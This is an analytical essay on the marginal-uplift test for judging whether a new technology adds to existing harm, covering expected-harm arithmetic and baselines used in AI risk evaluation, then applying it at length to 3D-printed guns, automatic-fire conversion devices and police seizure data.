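# The marginal-uplift test: does a new technology add to harm that was already possible?

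## What the marginal-uplift test asks

Under the marginal-uplift test, a technology counts as adding to harm only to the extent that people can do more harm with it than they could already do without it. The standard example is the 3D-printed gun. In 2026 New York passed a law that could require sellers to fit 3D printers with technology that blocks the printing of guns (Lieb 2026, *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*). California had its own law by October (Udinmwen 2026, *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*). One objection to such laws is that anyone with hardware-store parts could already make a working gun by hand, so the printer changes nothing.

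Whether that reply succeeds depends on what "changes nothing" means, which a few terms help clarify. A 3D printer is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for legitimate and harmful purposes. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a technology than without it. The baseline is the situation without the technology. Absolute risk is the total expected harm, whatever its source, and marginal risk is the expected harm with the technology minus the expected harm in the baseline.

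Uplift applies to a person and marginal risk to a society, so one can be large while the other is small. A hobbyist who learns to print a gun but has no wish to hurt anyone has gained considerable uplift while adding almost nothing to marginal risk. Writers on AI often blur this distinction, and they also disagree about what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists the conflicting uses. Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, reserves the word for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do real-world harm. OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, has used it to mean the change from one version of a model to the next, which doesn't involve a human.

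### The arithmetic of expected harm

Researchers who model misuse write expected harm as a product. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply the number of people or groups who carry out a type of attack by the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. For harms that a person attempts once, if ever, a slightly simpler version will do:

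expected harm = N × a × p × h

Here N is the number of people with harmful intent, a is the share of them who try, p is the share of those who succeed, and h is the harm per success. Marginal risk is this product with the technology (subscript 1) minus the product without it (subscript 0):

marginal risk = (N₁ × a₁ × p₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × a₀ × p₀ × h₀)

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a difference of the same form in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* and point out that the change can come from any of the factors or from several at once. Because the factors multiply, a technology that raised each of the four by 10% would raise expected harm by about 46%.

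An invented example shows why this matters for measurement. Take 1,000 people with harmful intent, and hold the harm per success fixed.

| | Baseline | With the technology | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with intent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Share who try | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| Share of those who succeed | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Successes | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Now suppose a researcher runs an uplift study, an experiment in which some volunteers do a task with the technology while a control group does the same task without it. She tells everyone in both groups to try. She finds success rates of 3% with the technology and 2% without it, applies the higher rate to the 100 attempts that people were already making, and predicts 3 successes. The true number is 6, so she has missed half of the total harm and three of the four additional successes. She ran the experiment correctly, but because she told everyone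 to try, it could not measure whether the technology led more people to try.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, call the rise in the probability of success "efficacy uplift" and the rise in the number of attempts "volume uplift". They divide the total increase between the two by taking logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. In the invented example, this method attributes 63% of the increase to the extra attempts and 37% to the better success rate. In their own nine cyberattack scenarios, no single factor was the main driver. Most of the numbers in those scenarios came from language models playing the part of experts, and Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative, so the finding is weak evidence about cybercrime. It does at least show that careful modellers see no reason to assume that most of the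 added risk comes from a higher success rate per attempt.

Nine human specialists also assessed one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small firm. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Part of the gap may be an artefact, since a probability cannot exceed 1 and a head count has no upper limit. Still, the disagreement is a problem because experiments leave out the number of attackers, which is also among the factors that expert judgment helps least to estimate.

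The factors can also work against each other. A technology that makes an attack easier may draw in less skilled people, an effect that Murray and colleagues ask their experts to consider. If the original 100 people in the example now succeed 4% of the time, and 200 newcomers succeed only 1% of the time, there are 4 successes plus 2, so harm has tripled again. But 6 successes in 300 attempts is a success rate of 2%, the same as before, so an analyst who looked only at the success rate would conclude that the technology had no effect.

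### Relative and absolute increases

The increase in the first version of the example can be stated in relative terms (harm tripled) or in absolute terms (4 more people in 1,000 succeeded). The two can leave very different impressions, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue for the absolute figure in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Heart attacks kill millions of people a year and sharks kill a handful, so a 5% rise means a very large number of extra deaths from heart attacks and less than one from sharks.

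A ratio also depends on how the baseline is counted. Anterola and colleagues anchor their cyber model to an estimate of about $500 billion a year in global damage from cybercrime, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI counted $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to it in 2024. If AI added $5 billion a year, the same $5 billion would be 1% of the global estimate and 30% of the FBI's count, so a company spokesman and a campaigner could each cite the percentage that suited them.

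Ratios are still useful. Experiments with a control group produce them, and for rare catastrophes they may be the only measure available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for marginal measures in general, because there is too little data to estimate the absolute risk of an event that has hardly ever happened, while a comparison can still be meaningful. But the right response to a doubled risk depends on whether it started at one in a hundred or one in a billion, so a report should give both the ratio and at least a rough estimate of the baseline risk.

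### Four choices that decide the answer

Two people can apply the test to the same technology, make no errors, and reach opposite conclusions. This is usually because they differ on whose abilities to measure, what to compare them with, which outcome to count, or how big an increase has to be before it matters.

Marginal uplift depends first on whose abilities are being measured. A tool that gives a beginner most of the ability they need may add nothing for a specialist, and a beginner may gain nothing from a tool that takes specialist knowledge to use. In the cyber scenarios of Murray and colleagues, the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm most for amateurs sending fraudulent emails. For espionage by the most capable states, the estimate fell below the baseline, which they attribute partly to how the simulated experts set their ranges. An average over all attackers would describe neither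 group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore treats a trial's result as evidence about one configuration of people, task and AI system, and warns against reading it as a fact about AI in general.

Anyone using the test has to set a baseline by deciding how much else to remove along with the technology. For AI, Williams and colleagues list several candidates: human performance on the task, the world as it stood at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts such candidates by whether they include the AI models already available. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues' framework for models with published weights compares them with existing technology, including closed models and the internet. Older industries also use baselines. European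 transport regulators apply a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That baseline works because regulators have already held the existing trains to a standard, an assurance that is missing when nobody has checked the technology used for comparison.

A researcher also has to choose which outcome to measure. It could be written answers, completed steps, working devices, attacks or deaths, and each is harder to measure than the one before it but closer to what people care about. An outcome that stops short of harm captures only part of p in the formula and doesn't measure h. The time limit matters too. Koessler and colleagues note that a risk assessment covering 12 months would fit a company's business cycle but would leave out a biological weapon that takes several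 years to develop.

The last part of the test is the size of the increase. Company policies tend to describe the limit with an adjective rather than a number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one policy that sets its limit at "material uplift" over public research and tools and proposes to measure uplift in controlled trials, but never says how much uplift is material. A trial can measure uplift, but someone still has to decide how much is too much. Koessler and colleagues want companies or regulators to set that limit beforehand, for instance as a cap in percentage points on the added chance of a given amount of damage, because a company that sees the result first has a strong incentive to find it acceptable.

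Other industries show that precise limits are possible. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits apply to absolute risk, which for a reactor is nearly the same as added risk, because nobody near the site faced a reactor accident before the plant existed. The two differ much more for guns, bombs and computer crime, which already cause a lot of harm without the new technology.

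### "They could do it anyway"

Most uses of the test assume substitution, meaning that people can switch to another method when one is blocked or becomes harder or more expensive to use. On this reasoning, restricting the new technology only sends people back to the old method, and the harm happens anyway. Lawyers use a related "but-for" test of causation, which Koessler and colleagues apply to AI by asking whether the harm would have occurred without the model.

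In the invented example, all 1,000 people could have tried by the old method, but only 100 did. With the new technology, 200 try. The additional 100 had the old method available but didn't use it, perhaps because it was too slow, too difficult or too likely to end in arrest. All 200 could have tried without the new technology, but only 100 would have, and marginal risk depends on how many would have.

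Researchers can measure how often people switch, and the best-known case comes close to full substitution. US airports brought in metal detectors and tighter screening in the early 1970s after a run of hijackings. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to crime-prevention research, summarises a review of five studies of the change. Hijackings fell by about 6 per unit of time, while other terrorist events, such as bombings, assassinations and hostage-takings, rose by about 6.8. The combined change was not statistically significant, so an evaluator could call the policy a success only by counting hijackings alone. The studies are less independent than their number suggests, though, because four of the five used data from the same period, 1968 to 1988.

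Not everyone reads the episode as proof that attackers always find another way. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, found that some methods of attack were substitutes and others were complements, which rise and fall together, so a measure against one complement can also reduce the other. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, reexamined the metal detectors and argued that displacement, the criminologists' word for substitution, often depends on the kind of incident.

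For ordinary crime, substitution looks like the less common result. Guerette and Bower (2017), in *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits*, examined 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder to commit in a particular setting. They found displacement in 26% of 574 observations. That figure measures how often some crime moved, not how much, and committed terrorists may be harder to deter than burglars. Even so, anyone who claims that blocking a technology would achieve nothing owes some evidence of how the particular people involved would respond to the extra expense and difficulty.

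### Small marginal risk, large absolute risk

Even where substitution is complete, the test answers a narrower question than many people assume. If 1,000 people a year already succeed in causing some harm and a new technology raises that number to 1,001, the marginal risk is one success a year and the absolute risk is 1,001. The technology is responsible for very little of the harm, but the situation is still dreadful, and the test does not address whether to tolerate it.

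Some critics think this makes the whole idea an excuse. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI developers point to others already building dangerous systems and then take responsibility only for the extra danger of building one more. The post compares them to a poorly secured laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, or about 11% over a year.

Suppose ten laboratories each have an independent 1% chance of starting a pandemic in a given month. The chance that at least one does so is 9.6%, and an eleventh laboratory with the same risk raises it to 10.5%. That is only about a tenth more in relative terms, but the added 0.9 percentage points are almost the full point the laboratory would have added if it were the only one. Correctly applied, the marginal-uplift test therefore doesn't excuse the eleventh laboratory, because the risks of accidents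 at separate laboratories add up. Misuse can work differently. An attacker who can get the same help from any of ten tools gains little from an eleventh, so its developer has some grounds for arguing that it adds little harm. In both cases, the risk from the first ten remains until someone reduces it.

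## 3D-printed guns compared with simple improvised guns

The baseline for printed guns is high because people have made firearms by hand, well or badly, for as long as firearms have existed, and modern firearms still rely on nineteenth-century engineering. In *Beyond State Control*, a study for the Geneva research centre Small Arms Survey, Hays and Jenzen-Jones (2018) conclude that the world's stock of handmade small arms and light weapons must run into the millions, though nobody has a reliable count.

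They also distinguish simple improvised guns from "craft-produced" guns, or workshop guns, which the hardware-store argument blurs together. A simple improvised gun takes basic tools and little skill to make, and it usually fires a single shot. A craft-produced gun takes a trained maker and specialised equipment, and the best ones pass for factory products.

### The record without printers

Resistance movements made both submachine guns and crude shotguns during the Second World War. In Warsaw, the Polish underground built about 755 submachine guns in a hidden workshop beneath a chicken-wire business. Makers at several sites supplied the parts. In the Philippines, fighters against the Japanese occupation made shotguns that took very little skill to build, and guns of that type remain among the most common improvised weapons in the world.

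Later insurgents did the same when they ran short of factory guns. Rebels in Kenya and Cyprus improvised guns to use against the British, and paramilitaries on both sides in Northern Ireland built their own, as did the FARC guerrillas in Colombia. Chechen separatists produced a submachine gun that cost about $100. A crude gun only has to work once if the user plans to capture a better one. In April 2004 a separatist used one of the submachine guns to kill two Russian officers in Grozny, took their weapons and escaped.

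Criminals have also long made their own guns. American teenage gangs of the 1950s made single-shot "zip guns" that were inaccurate and often injured the person firing them. Several murders followed, and states passed laws against the guns. Indonesian police reported that 98% of the guns they took from robbery suspects in 2013 were homemade, but air-rifle makers had produced most of them. In São Paulo, 48% of the submachine guns that police recovered in 2011 and 2012 were homemade, but beginners do not usually build submachine guns. These figures show what criminals can get if they know a gunsmith. They are much weaker evidence of what one person can make alone in a garage, which is the case the hardware-store argument depends on.

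A killing in Japan is better evidence on that point. In July 2022 a man shot dead Shinzo Abe, the former prime minister, with a gun he had made. Small Arms Survey, Instituto Sou da Paz and UNIDIR's *The growing and multifaceted global threat of privately made and other non-industrial* (2024), a working paper for a United Nations conference, classes the weapon as a "rudimentary" artisanal gun, the crudest of its categories. So an assassin in a country with very strict gun laws needed neither a printer nor a black market. The case can't show how many others would succeed if they tried, because people who try to build a gun and fail rarely make the news.

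A British statistic that seems to show improvised guns are common also counts converted guns. Veilleux-Lepage (2021), in *CTRL, HATE, PRINT*, writes that improvised or modified guns made up nearly 90% of those used in crime in the United Kingdom in 2011 and 2012. A figure of about 80% also circulates. Both figures trace back to Hays and Jenzen-Jones, who give 80% and count improvised, workshop and converted guns together. A converted gun is a factory product, such as a blank-firing pistol or a deactivated souvenir, that someone has altered to fire live ammunition. Elsewhere in the same study, Hays and Jenzen-Jones treat conversion as a separate category.

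The sourcing is also thin. The main text attributes the figure to senior law enforcement and intelligence officials, but the endnote cites one interview with one intelligence source in April 2016. Even if the 80% figure is right, the share of guns made from scratch could be anywhere from tiny to very large. The figure is better evidence that British criminals at the time had trouble getting ordinary factory guns.

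### From the Liberator to the hybrids

Printed guns vary at least as much as handmade ones. Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues (2024), in *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms*, sort them into three kinds:

- A fully printed gun is plastic apart from a few small parts.
- A hybrid combines printed parts with metal ones that the law does not control, so that metal takes the pressure of the shot.
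- A printed-frame gun is a set of factory parts in a printed frame, the piece that holds a gun together. In the United States the frame is the only piece that the law treats as a firearm, so printing it avoids the one regulated purchase.

3D-printed guns became famous in May 2013, when Defense Distributed, an American group founded by the activist Cody Wilson, released the files for the Liberator, a fully printed, single-shot plastic pistol. It was named after a crude American pistol from the Second World War, which resistance fighters were meant to use to take a better weapon from an enemy. The group estimated that people downloaded the files 100,000 times in the few days before the US State Department ordered their removal.

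Several governments then printed copies and fired them. According to Walther's *Printing Insecurity* (2014), Austria's interior ministry judged the pistol a deadly weapon, but its testers had to change the barrel after every shot. The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) made copies from different plastics. One blew up in the test chamber, while others fired up to eight rounds, as IBTimes UK's *US Ballistics Experts Blow up 3D Printed Liberator Gun in Tests* reported. In WVTF's local radio report *Plastic Guns Made With 3-D Printers Pose New Security Concerns* (2013), an ATF official likewise said that some low-grade plastics could explode in the user's hand, while some harder ones could fire several times. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ Monitoring* (2021) later described the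 tests less favorably, reporting that a Liberator fired one shot or a few before it destroyed itself.

Walther's account of the ATF tests suggests that the plastic used explains most of the difference between these results. When the gun held together, its bullet could pierce a human skull. A Liberator could therefore kill someone or maim its owner, and a person printing one at home had no good way to be sure which to expect.

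Fully printed guns have improved since then, but not enormously. Veilleux-Lepage describes a plastic rifle that a Canadian hobbyist fired 14 times before it was beyond repair. In 2019 the FBI tested another fully printed design and found it functional and lethal.

The bigger change came around 2020 with better hybrids and printed-frame guns. Veilleux-Lepage considers hybrids comparable to some mass-produced guns. Schaufelbühl and colleagues say nearly the same of the most common hybrid, a semi-automatic, and add that a printed-frame gun can fully match a factory gun. The claim about printed-frame guns is easy to believe because the parts under most stress are factory-made. The claim about hybrids has less evidence to support it. All the government tests described above used fully printed guns, and by 2021 ATF had not set out to test hybrids on its own initiative. The ATF officials whom the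 auditors interviewed had not heard of the design that the FBI had tested two years earlier.

Printing guns in metal would remove most of the doubts about strength, but it is expensive. In 2013 an American company, Solid Concepts, printed a metal pistol and said it had fired more than 600 rounds without a malfunction. The company offered copies at $11,900 each. In 2021 the industrial printers that could make such a gun still cost several hundred thousand dollars, and the auditors put the price of a metal printer in general at about $100,000. In the period these sources cover, "printed gun" therefore means, in practice, a gun made of plastic or of plastic and metal.

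### Feature by feature

The table compares these guns with simple improvised ones, leaving out workshop guns because the hardware-store argument is not about them.

| Feature | Simple improvised gun | Printed gun | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Basic metalwork | Use of a printer, plus finishing and assembly | Expert judgement, with disagreement |
| Time | Probably hours or days | Hours of machine time, plus handwork | Little direct evidence |
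| Cost | From under $10 to about $80 | Under $400 for one hybrid; about $700 for a printed-frame pistol, printer included | Reported prices and estimates |
| Reliability | Poor | Poor for the Liberator; much better for later hybrids | Tests for the Liberator; otherwise expert judgement |
| Repeat fire | Usually one shot | One shot for the Liberator; semi-automatic for many later guns | Known designs |
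| Danger to user | Often injures the shooter | Some Liberators exploded | Tests for the Liberator; historical reports for improvised guns |
| Traceability | Usually no serial number | Usually no serial number | Police and forensic experience |
| Ease of copying | Depends on each maker's hands | One file gives nearly the same part anywhere | Forensic experience and inference |

Any tests mentioned in the table were of the printed gun only. Hays and Jenzen-Jones examined dozens of handmade weapons themselves, but a specialist's appraisal is not the same as firing both kinds of gun side by side until they break. The claim that hybrids are more reliable than improvised guns is therefore a judgement, though probably a sound one.

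Improvised guns are much cheaper than 3D-printed ones. Hays and Jenzen-Jones list a Nigerian shotgun at $24, and crude single-shot guns at about $80 in Australia and as little as $8 in India. Some Americans have made improvised guns for about $6 each to hand them in at police buy-backs, which have paid as much as $300. The auditors estimated that a 9 mm pistol with a printed frame cost about $700, including the printer, compared with $780 for a kit of unfinished parts and $499 to $726 for a new pistol from a licensed dealer. Later printed guns cost less because the owner already has the printer, but the saving is small, since basic printers cost as little as $150 by 2021.

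Time is harder to compare. Craftsmen who make guns for a living often need between 12 hours and a week, according to Hays and Jenzen-Jones, but they have workshops and practice. A printer can run unattended, so its hours matter less. Finishing and assembly still need a person's attention, and a beginner has to allow time for failed prints and for learning to use the machine.

Experts disagree most about how much skill is needed. ATF officials told the auditors that making a gun with a printer required technical knowledge that the average person lacks. The auditors replied that printing a frame might soon take less knowledge than finishing one from a kit. Both could be right, since printing could be too hard for most people and still be easier than finishing a kit. But neither side compared printers with hand tools, which is the comparison at issue here. Hays and Jenzen-Jones say that anybody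 with ammunition needs only basic fabrication skills to make a crude but working gun with hand tools. None of these opinions comes from an uplift study that gave some novices a printer and others hand tools.

Printed guns are about as hard to trace as simple improvised guns. Both usually lack a serial number, and both are difficult for forensic examiners. A person can also make either one in private, without a seller or middleman who might later talk to the police. The uplift in untraceability over improvised guns is therefore close to zero. Untraceability is an added danger only in comparison with factory guns, though writers often present it as the special danger of printed guns.

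The printer does seem to add something on the two remaining points, repeat fire and copying. Abe's killer had one target, but a gun that needs reloading after each shot is far less useful to someone who means to kill a crowd or to fight the police afterwards. Walther similarly argues that once a hijacker has fired a Liberator, the passengers have little left to fear, and a knife might serve him better. A working semi-automatic hybrid removes that limit. In the formula for expected harm, the gain would mostly be in h, the harm per success, so a study that only counted how many people ended up with a working gun would miss it.

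Copying matters because handmade guns are hard to reproduce consistently. Firearms examiners have found that parts from illegal workshops in the Philippines may not fit another gun of the same model, even when the same maker built both. A digital file avoids that problem, and everyone who downloads a new version gets the improvements to the design. Written plans also spread, and police have found copies of one British designer's handmade submachine gun among biker gangs in Australia and militants in Indonesia. But a written plan takes skill to follow, whereas a printer does part of the work. I expect printing to increase the number of people who try to make a gun more than it increases the success of those who would have tried anyway.

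The table leaves out what frightened people most in 2013, which was that a plastic gun might pass through a metal detector that would catch a simple improvised gun made of metal. ATF confirmed in tests that the Liberator could pass through one. A British journalist carried a Liberator onto a London–Paris train, but without the firing pin or ammunition. Walther points out that a real attacker would have had to get both past security. Hybrids and printed-frame guns contain a good deal of metal, so the hardest printed guns to detect are plastic ones like the Liberator, which are also the most likely to fail.

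### The Halle attack

On 9 October 2019, a far-right extremist, Stephan Balliet, tried to force his way into a synagogue in Halle, Germany, while streaming the attack online. He could not get in, and he shot two people dead nearby. According to Veilleux-Lepage, he had brought explosives and six guns, five of them improvised. The improvised guns were made mostly of steel, aluminium and wood. In a document he posted beforehand, Balliet wrote that one of his aims was to "prove the viability of improvised weapons". His guns malfunctioned repeatedly, and he complained on the livestream, "I have certainly managed to prove how absurd improvised weapons are!"

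Schaufelbühl and colleagues found that early reports of partly printed guns in the Halle attack were untrue, and news outlets corrected them, but Halle still has a reputation as the first terrorist attack with printed guns. One gun in Balliet's collection did have printed parts, and a photograph showed a printed accessory on another. The attack itself is evidence about the baseline, the harm that was already possible without printed guns.

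Balliet also used homemade ammunition, so his guns' malfunctions don't establish that the baseline is weak, or that a determined man with improvised guns will mostly fail. Veilleux-Lepage says it is unclear whether the guns or the ammunition caused the malfunctions. The livestream can't settle this, because a gun failing to fire can look much the same on video either way. Firing the same guns with factory ammunition would help to separate the two explanations.

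The difference matters a lot for the marginal-uplift test. If the guns caused the failures, a more dependable printed design might have let him kill more people, and the uplift from printing could be large. If the ammunition caused them, a printed gun with the same cartridges might well have failed too. Every gun in this section needs ammunition, and printing has done little to supply it. Walther reports that early printed bullets performed very poorly. In countries that control ammunition tightly, cartridges may be harder to get than guns, in which case a better way of making guns would add less than it seems to.

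Veilleux-Lepage also cites a warning from Daniel Koehler, who researches extremism. Koehler thinks Balliet achieved enough in the eyes of his intended audience to encourage others to refine such weapons. This is possible, but the attack alone can't confirm a prediction about imitators.

### Easier routes, and for whom

Several experts think that printing changes little. Veilleux-Lepage writes that it does not necessarily represent a "true paradigmatic shift", because violent groups made guns long before printers existed and easier routes remain. Anders Breivik and Brenton Tarrant, who carried out massacres in Norway and New Zealand, both bought their guns legally under false pretences. ATF officials similarly told the auditors that few printed guns appear in American crime because criminals can buy from a private seller or a trafficker, send someone with a clean record into a shop, or finish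 a gun from a kit. In *Metal 3D Printing Is Showing Its Mettle*, Patel reports that Philip Cook, a gun-policy expert at Duke University, considers assembling an untraceable metal gun from available parts much easier and cheaper than printing one. Cook was talking about metal printing, where the cost gap is widest.

Walther supports the same conclusion by noting that only 79 million of an estimated 650 million civilian guns worldwide were registered, so a criminal might find it easier to get an unregistered metal gun, which would also work better than a Liberator. I don't think these figures are enough to support the conclusion, because about 270 million of the guns were in the United States, which doesn't help someone in Japan get one. Walther was also writing in 2014, when the Liberator was still the main example of a 3D-printed gun, and he did say that progress in printing would need watching.

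Schaufelbühl and colleagues, by contrast, describe printed guns as an emerging "cost-effective and reliable alternative" to conventional ones, citing cheap printers, better designs and clearer instructions. The Inspector General's auditors thought that falling prices and rising quality made wider criminal use likely. Small Arms Survey, Instituto Sou da Paz and UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argue that the growing reliability of guns made outside factories has narrowed the gap with industrial weapons. In 2018, Hays and Jenzen-Jones expected black-market guns to remain more appealing than printed ones for the time being, but also expected printers to reduce the need for manufacturing experience.

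Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides use different baselines. The sceptics mostly compare printing a gun with buying one, while their opponents mostly compare it with making one by other means, or with what a printer could do ten years ago. It is consistent to believe both that printing has made homemade guns far better and that an American criminal has little reason to print one.

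In much of the United States, the right baseline for a printed gun is a bought one. A printed-frame pistol costs about as much as a new one from a shop, so an adult who can pass a background check gains little from printing except a gun without a serial number. Someone who cannot legally own a gun gains more, but also has the other routes that ATF listed. If those routes become harder to use, the uplift from printing rises even if printers do not change. The auditors warned, for example, that some barred buyers might turn to printing if the government required serial numbers and background checks for kits.

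Where guns are hard to buy, criminals have relied on other methods, such as converting or adapting existing weapons. Dutch police seize about 5,000 guns a year and estimate that roughly 40% are converted or modified. BBC News' *'Antique guns' adapted by criminals facing weapons shortage* describes how criminals in Britain began adapting antique and obsolete weapons after police and government restricted the supply of guns. By then, annual firearms offences had fallen to half their 2003 level. The restricted supply was only one cause of the fall, but so large a drop would be unlikely if antiques and improvised guns had been full substitutes for factory guns.

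Prices also suggest that simple improvised guns are worse substitutes than the hardware-store argument implies. A submachine gun from a workshop in the Philippines costs as little as 400 Australian dollars there and between 5,000 and 15,000 once smuggled into Australia. In Brazil, one illegal workshop sold its submachine guns for about $4,000 each, roughly double the price of similar factory guns, and a police investigator said buyers were paying for easy, unrestricted access. People do not pay this much for something they could easily replace in an afternoon with parts from a hardware store. Presumably they want a gun that fires more than once, or they lack the skill or patience to make their own.

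The case that printing adds to harm is therefore strongest for someone who lives where guns are scarce, has no criminal contacts, cannot do much metalwork, and wants a weapon that fires repeatedly. Without printing, that person could get a crude single-shot gun or nothing, so a hybrid would be a large step up, provided he could also find ammunition. The cases that Schaufelbühl and colleagues collected fit this reasoning, as makers seem to print the parts that their country's laws make hard to get. Most printed-frame guns turned up in the United States, where the other parts are easy to buy, while hybrids were the main type in Europe and Oceania, where laws often control those parts too.

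Many violent criminals don't match that description because they have contacts, but even a few would-be mass killers without contacts could make the marginal risk serious.

### Devices for automatic fire

Printers can also make small devices that convert a semi-automatic pistol or rifle to automatic fire, so that it keeps shooting while the user holds the trigger. US law treats the device itself as a machine gun. ATF tested a printed device in 2020 and found that it worked. Schaufelbühl and colleagues say that making and fitting one takes relatively little time and effort.

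The argument about hardware-store guns does not apply to these devices. Someone who wants one already has a factory-made gun and wants it to fire faster, so a crude single-shot weapon would be no substitute. The doubts about the strength of plastic guns do not apply either, because the factory gun still contains the explosion.

The proper baseline is the supply of conversion devices from other sources. Traffickers sell them, and they have turned up in shootings in parts of the United States. Chicago has taken legal action against a gun manufacturer because its pistols are so easy to convert. If a buyer could get a metal device just as cheaply and safely from a trafficker, the printer would add little. But a printer lets someone with no links to smugglers make the devices at home, in quantity. In October 2021 a court sentenced a West Virginia man to five years in prison for possessing an illegal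 silencer. At his sentencing, prosecutors presented evidence that he had also made hundreds of printed conversion devices and passed them on to hundreds of people. Veilleux-Lepage notes that he had disguised them as wall hooks and advertised on pages used by the Boogaloo movement, an armed anti-government network. One alleged customer was Steven Carrillo, whom prosecutors accused of two attacks on law enforcement officers in California.

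A printed hybrid adds most where factory guns are scarce, but a conversion device only works in a factory gun, so it adds most where such guns are plentiful. This reverses the usual effect of gun laws on the test. The sceptics are right that hardly anyone needs to print a whole gun where factory guns are plentiful.

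## Printed guns in police records and in the printer laws of 2026

Police find printed guns far more often than they did ten years ago. Supporters of the new printer laws treat that rise as evidence of a new danger, and they may be right. The marginal-uplift test also depends on what people with printed guns would have carried if printers did not exist, and police rarely learn that.

### What researchers have counted

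Schaufelbühl and colleagues made the widest search. Between February 2021 and August 2023 they checked news sites, police pages, blogs and social media, mostly in English, German, Spanish and French, and asked forensic and firearms experts for a few more cases. They counted events in which someone had broken the law with a printed gun or part, and also included police buy-backs. They found 186 cases, the earliest from Japan in 2014.

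In 164 of these, police seized guns or parts and nobody reported a shot. A gun went off in only eight cases, including accidents. Two of the eight were factory guns fitted with printed devices for automatic fire, two had printed frames and one was a hybrid. Nobody published the details of the other three.

That is very few shots for nine years of reports from around the world. Schaufelbühl and colleagues suggest that police may keep some cases quiet or that people may seldom fire these guns, but the data can't show which. Shootings usually make the news, but reporters may never find out how the gun was made.

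Four of the remaining cases were offers in Europe to sell the same hybrid design, at €900 to €2,500. Factory-made submachine guns cost more on average on the dark web, so the sellers apparently saw the hybrid as a cheaper, inferior substitute. The asking prices don't prove that anyone paid them.

Far-right extremists are a small group, but their reasons for printing are better documented. News reports in six languages and court records describe 35 incidents between January 2017 and June 2024. Twelve involved only digital files. In the other 23, someone tried to make or obtain a printed gun or part for one or more of four reasons: the gun's value as a symbol, adding to a stock of ordinary guns, avoiding the difficulty or risk of buying one, and money.

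The third motive, present in 17 cases, matters most here, but it covers people in very different positions. One American had a burglary conviction that barred him from owning a gun, so if he hadn't had a printer, he might have had to find a trafficker or go without a gun. A 17-year-old who was plotting to kill a friend asked an undercover officer for a hybrid but would have accepted a sawn-off shotgun. In at least six of the 23 cases, the person also had conventional guns.

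Britain had nine of the 35 incidents, more than any other country. Three of the nine involved only files, and British prosecutors readily use terrorism law against extremists who possess such files. One of the men they convicted had failed to make anything resembling a gun. Britain's high count may therefore reflect these prosecutions as well as any tendency of strict gun laws to push extremists towards printers.

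The largest numbers come from the United States, but they cover all privately made guns, meaning any made outside licensed manufacture, including those built from kits. Lieb reports that police submitted about 1,600 such guns recovered in crimes to federal authorities in 2017, and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The federal report behind these figures did not specify how many were printed. In the Canadian province of Ontario, the tracing programme received 5 privately made guns in 2020 and 213 in 2023, again counting every method of manufacture.

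A recovered gun was not necessarily used in a shooting. Schaufelbühl and colleagues cite a federal count of about 45,240 suspected privately made guns that American police recovered from 2016 to 2021. Of these, 692 (about 1.5%) turned up in investigations of murder or attempted murder.

### Why a rising count does not by itself show uplift

Part of the rise comes from a change in reporting. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found fewer than ten cases a year until 2020 and then a sharp jump in 2021, but they note that police began to publish many more such reports that year. The researchers also began collecting cases in 2021. A search that year would miss local news items from 2016 that had since disappeared, so their method may have exaggerated the jump. *Printing Violence* (2025), by Everytown, an American group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, uses the same data to report a 13-fold increase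 in incidents between one three-year period and the next. Incidents probably did increase, but the 13-fold figure is not reliable.

Printers have also become common. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that the number of printers worldwide had grown from an estimated 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million. If one owner in 10,000 printed a gun at both times, the number of such owners would have risen from 3 to 300. That increase would not show whether the 300 would otherwise have bought a pistol, built something cruder or done without.

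Some people print guns only to sell them at buy-backs. At one American buy-back, a man handed in printed guns and parts and received $21,000 in gift cards. He said his materials cost about $50, not counting the printer. The organisers later changed the rules. The data include his guns as printed guns, although they added nothing to harm.

Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret, because the laws differ. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found about 0.10 cases per 100,000 people in Canada and 0.02 in the United States. They counted crimes, and much of the United States allows people to print a gun at home for their own use, so a gun that would be counted in Canada may be legal and uncounted in the United States. The fivefold gap is also what one would expect if printing adds most where guns are harder to buy. Reporting habits do not obviously explain it, since police in both countries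 publicise such cases and American court records are unusually open.

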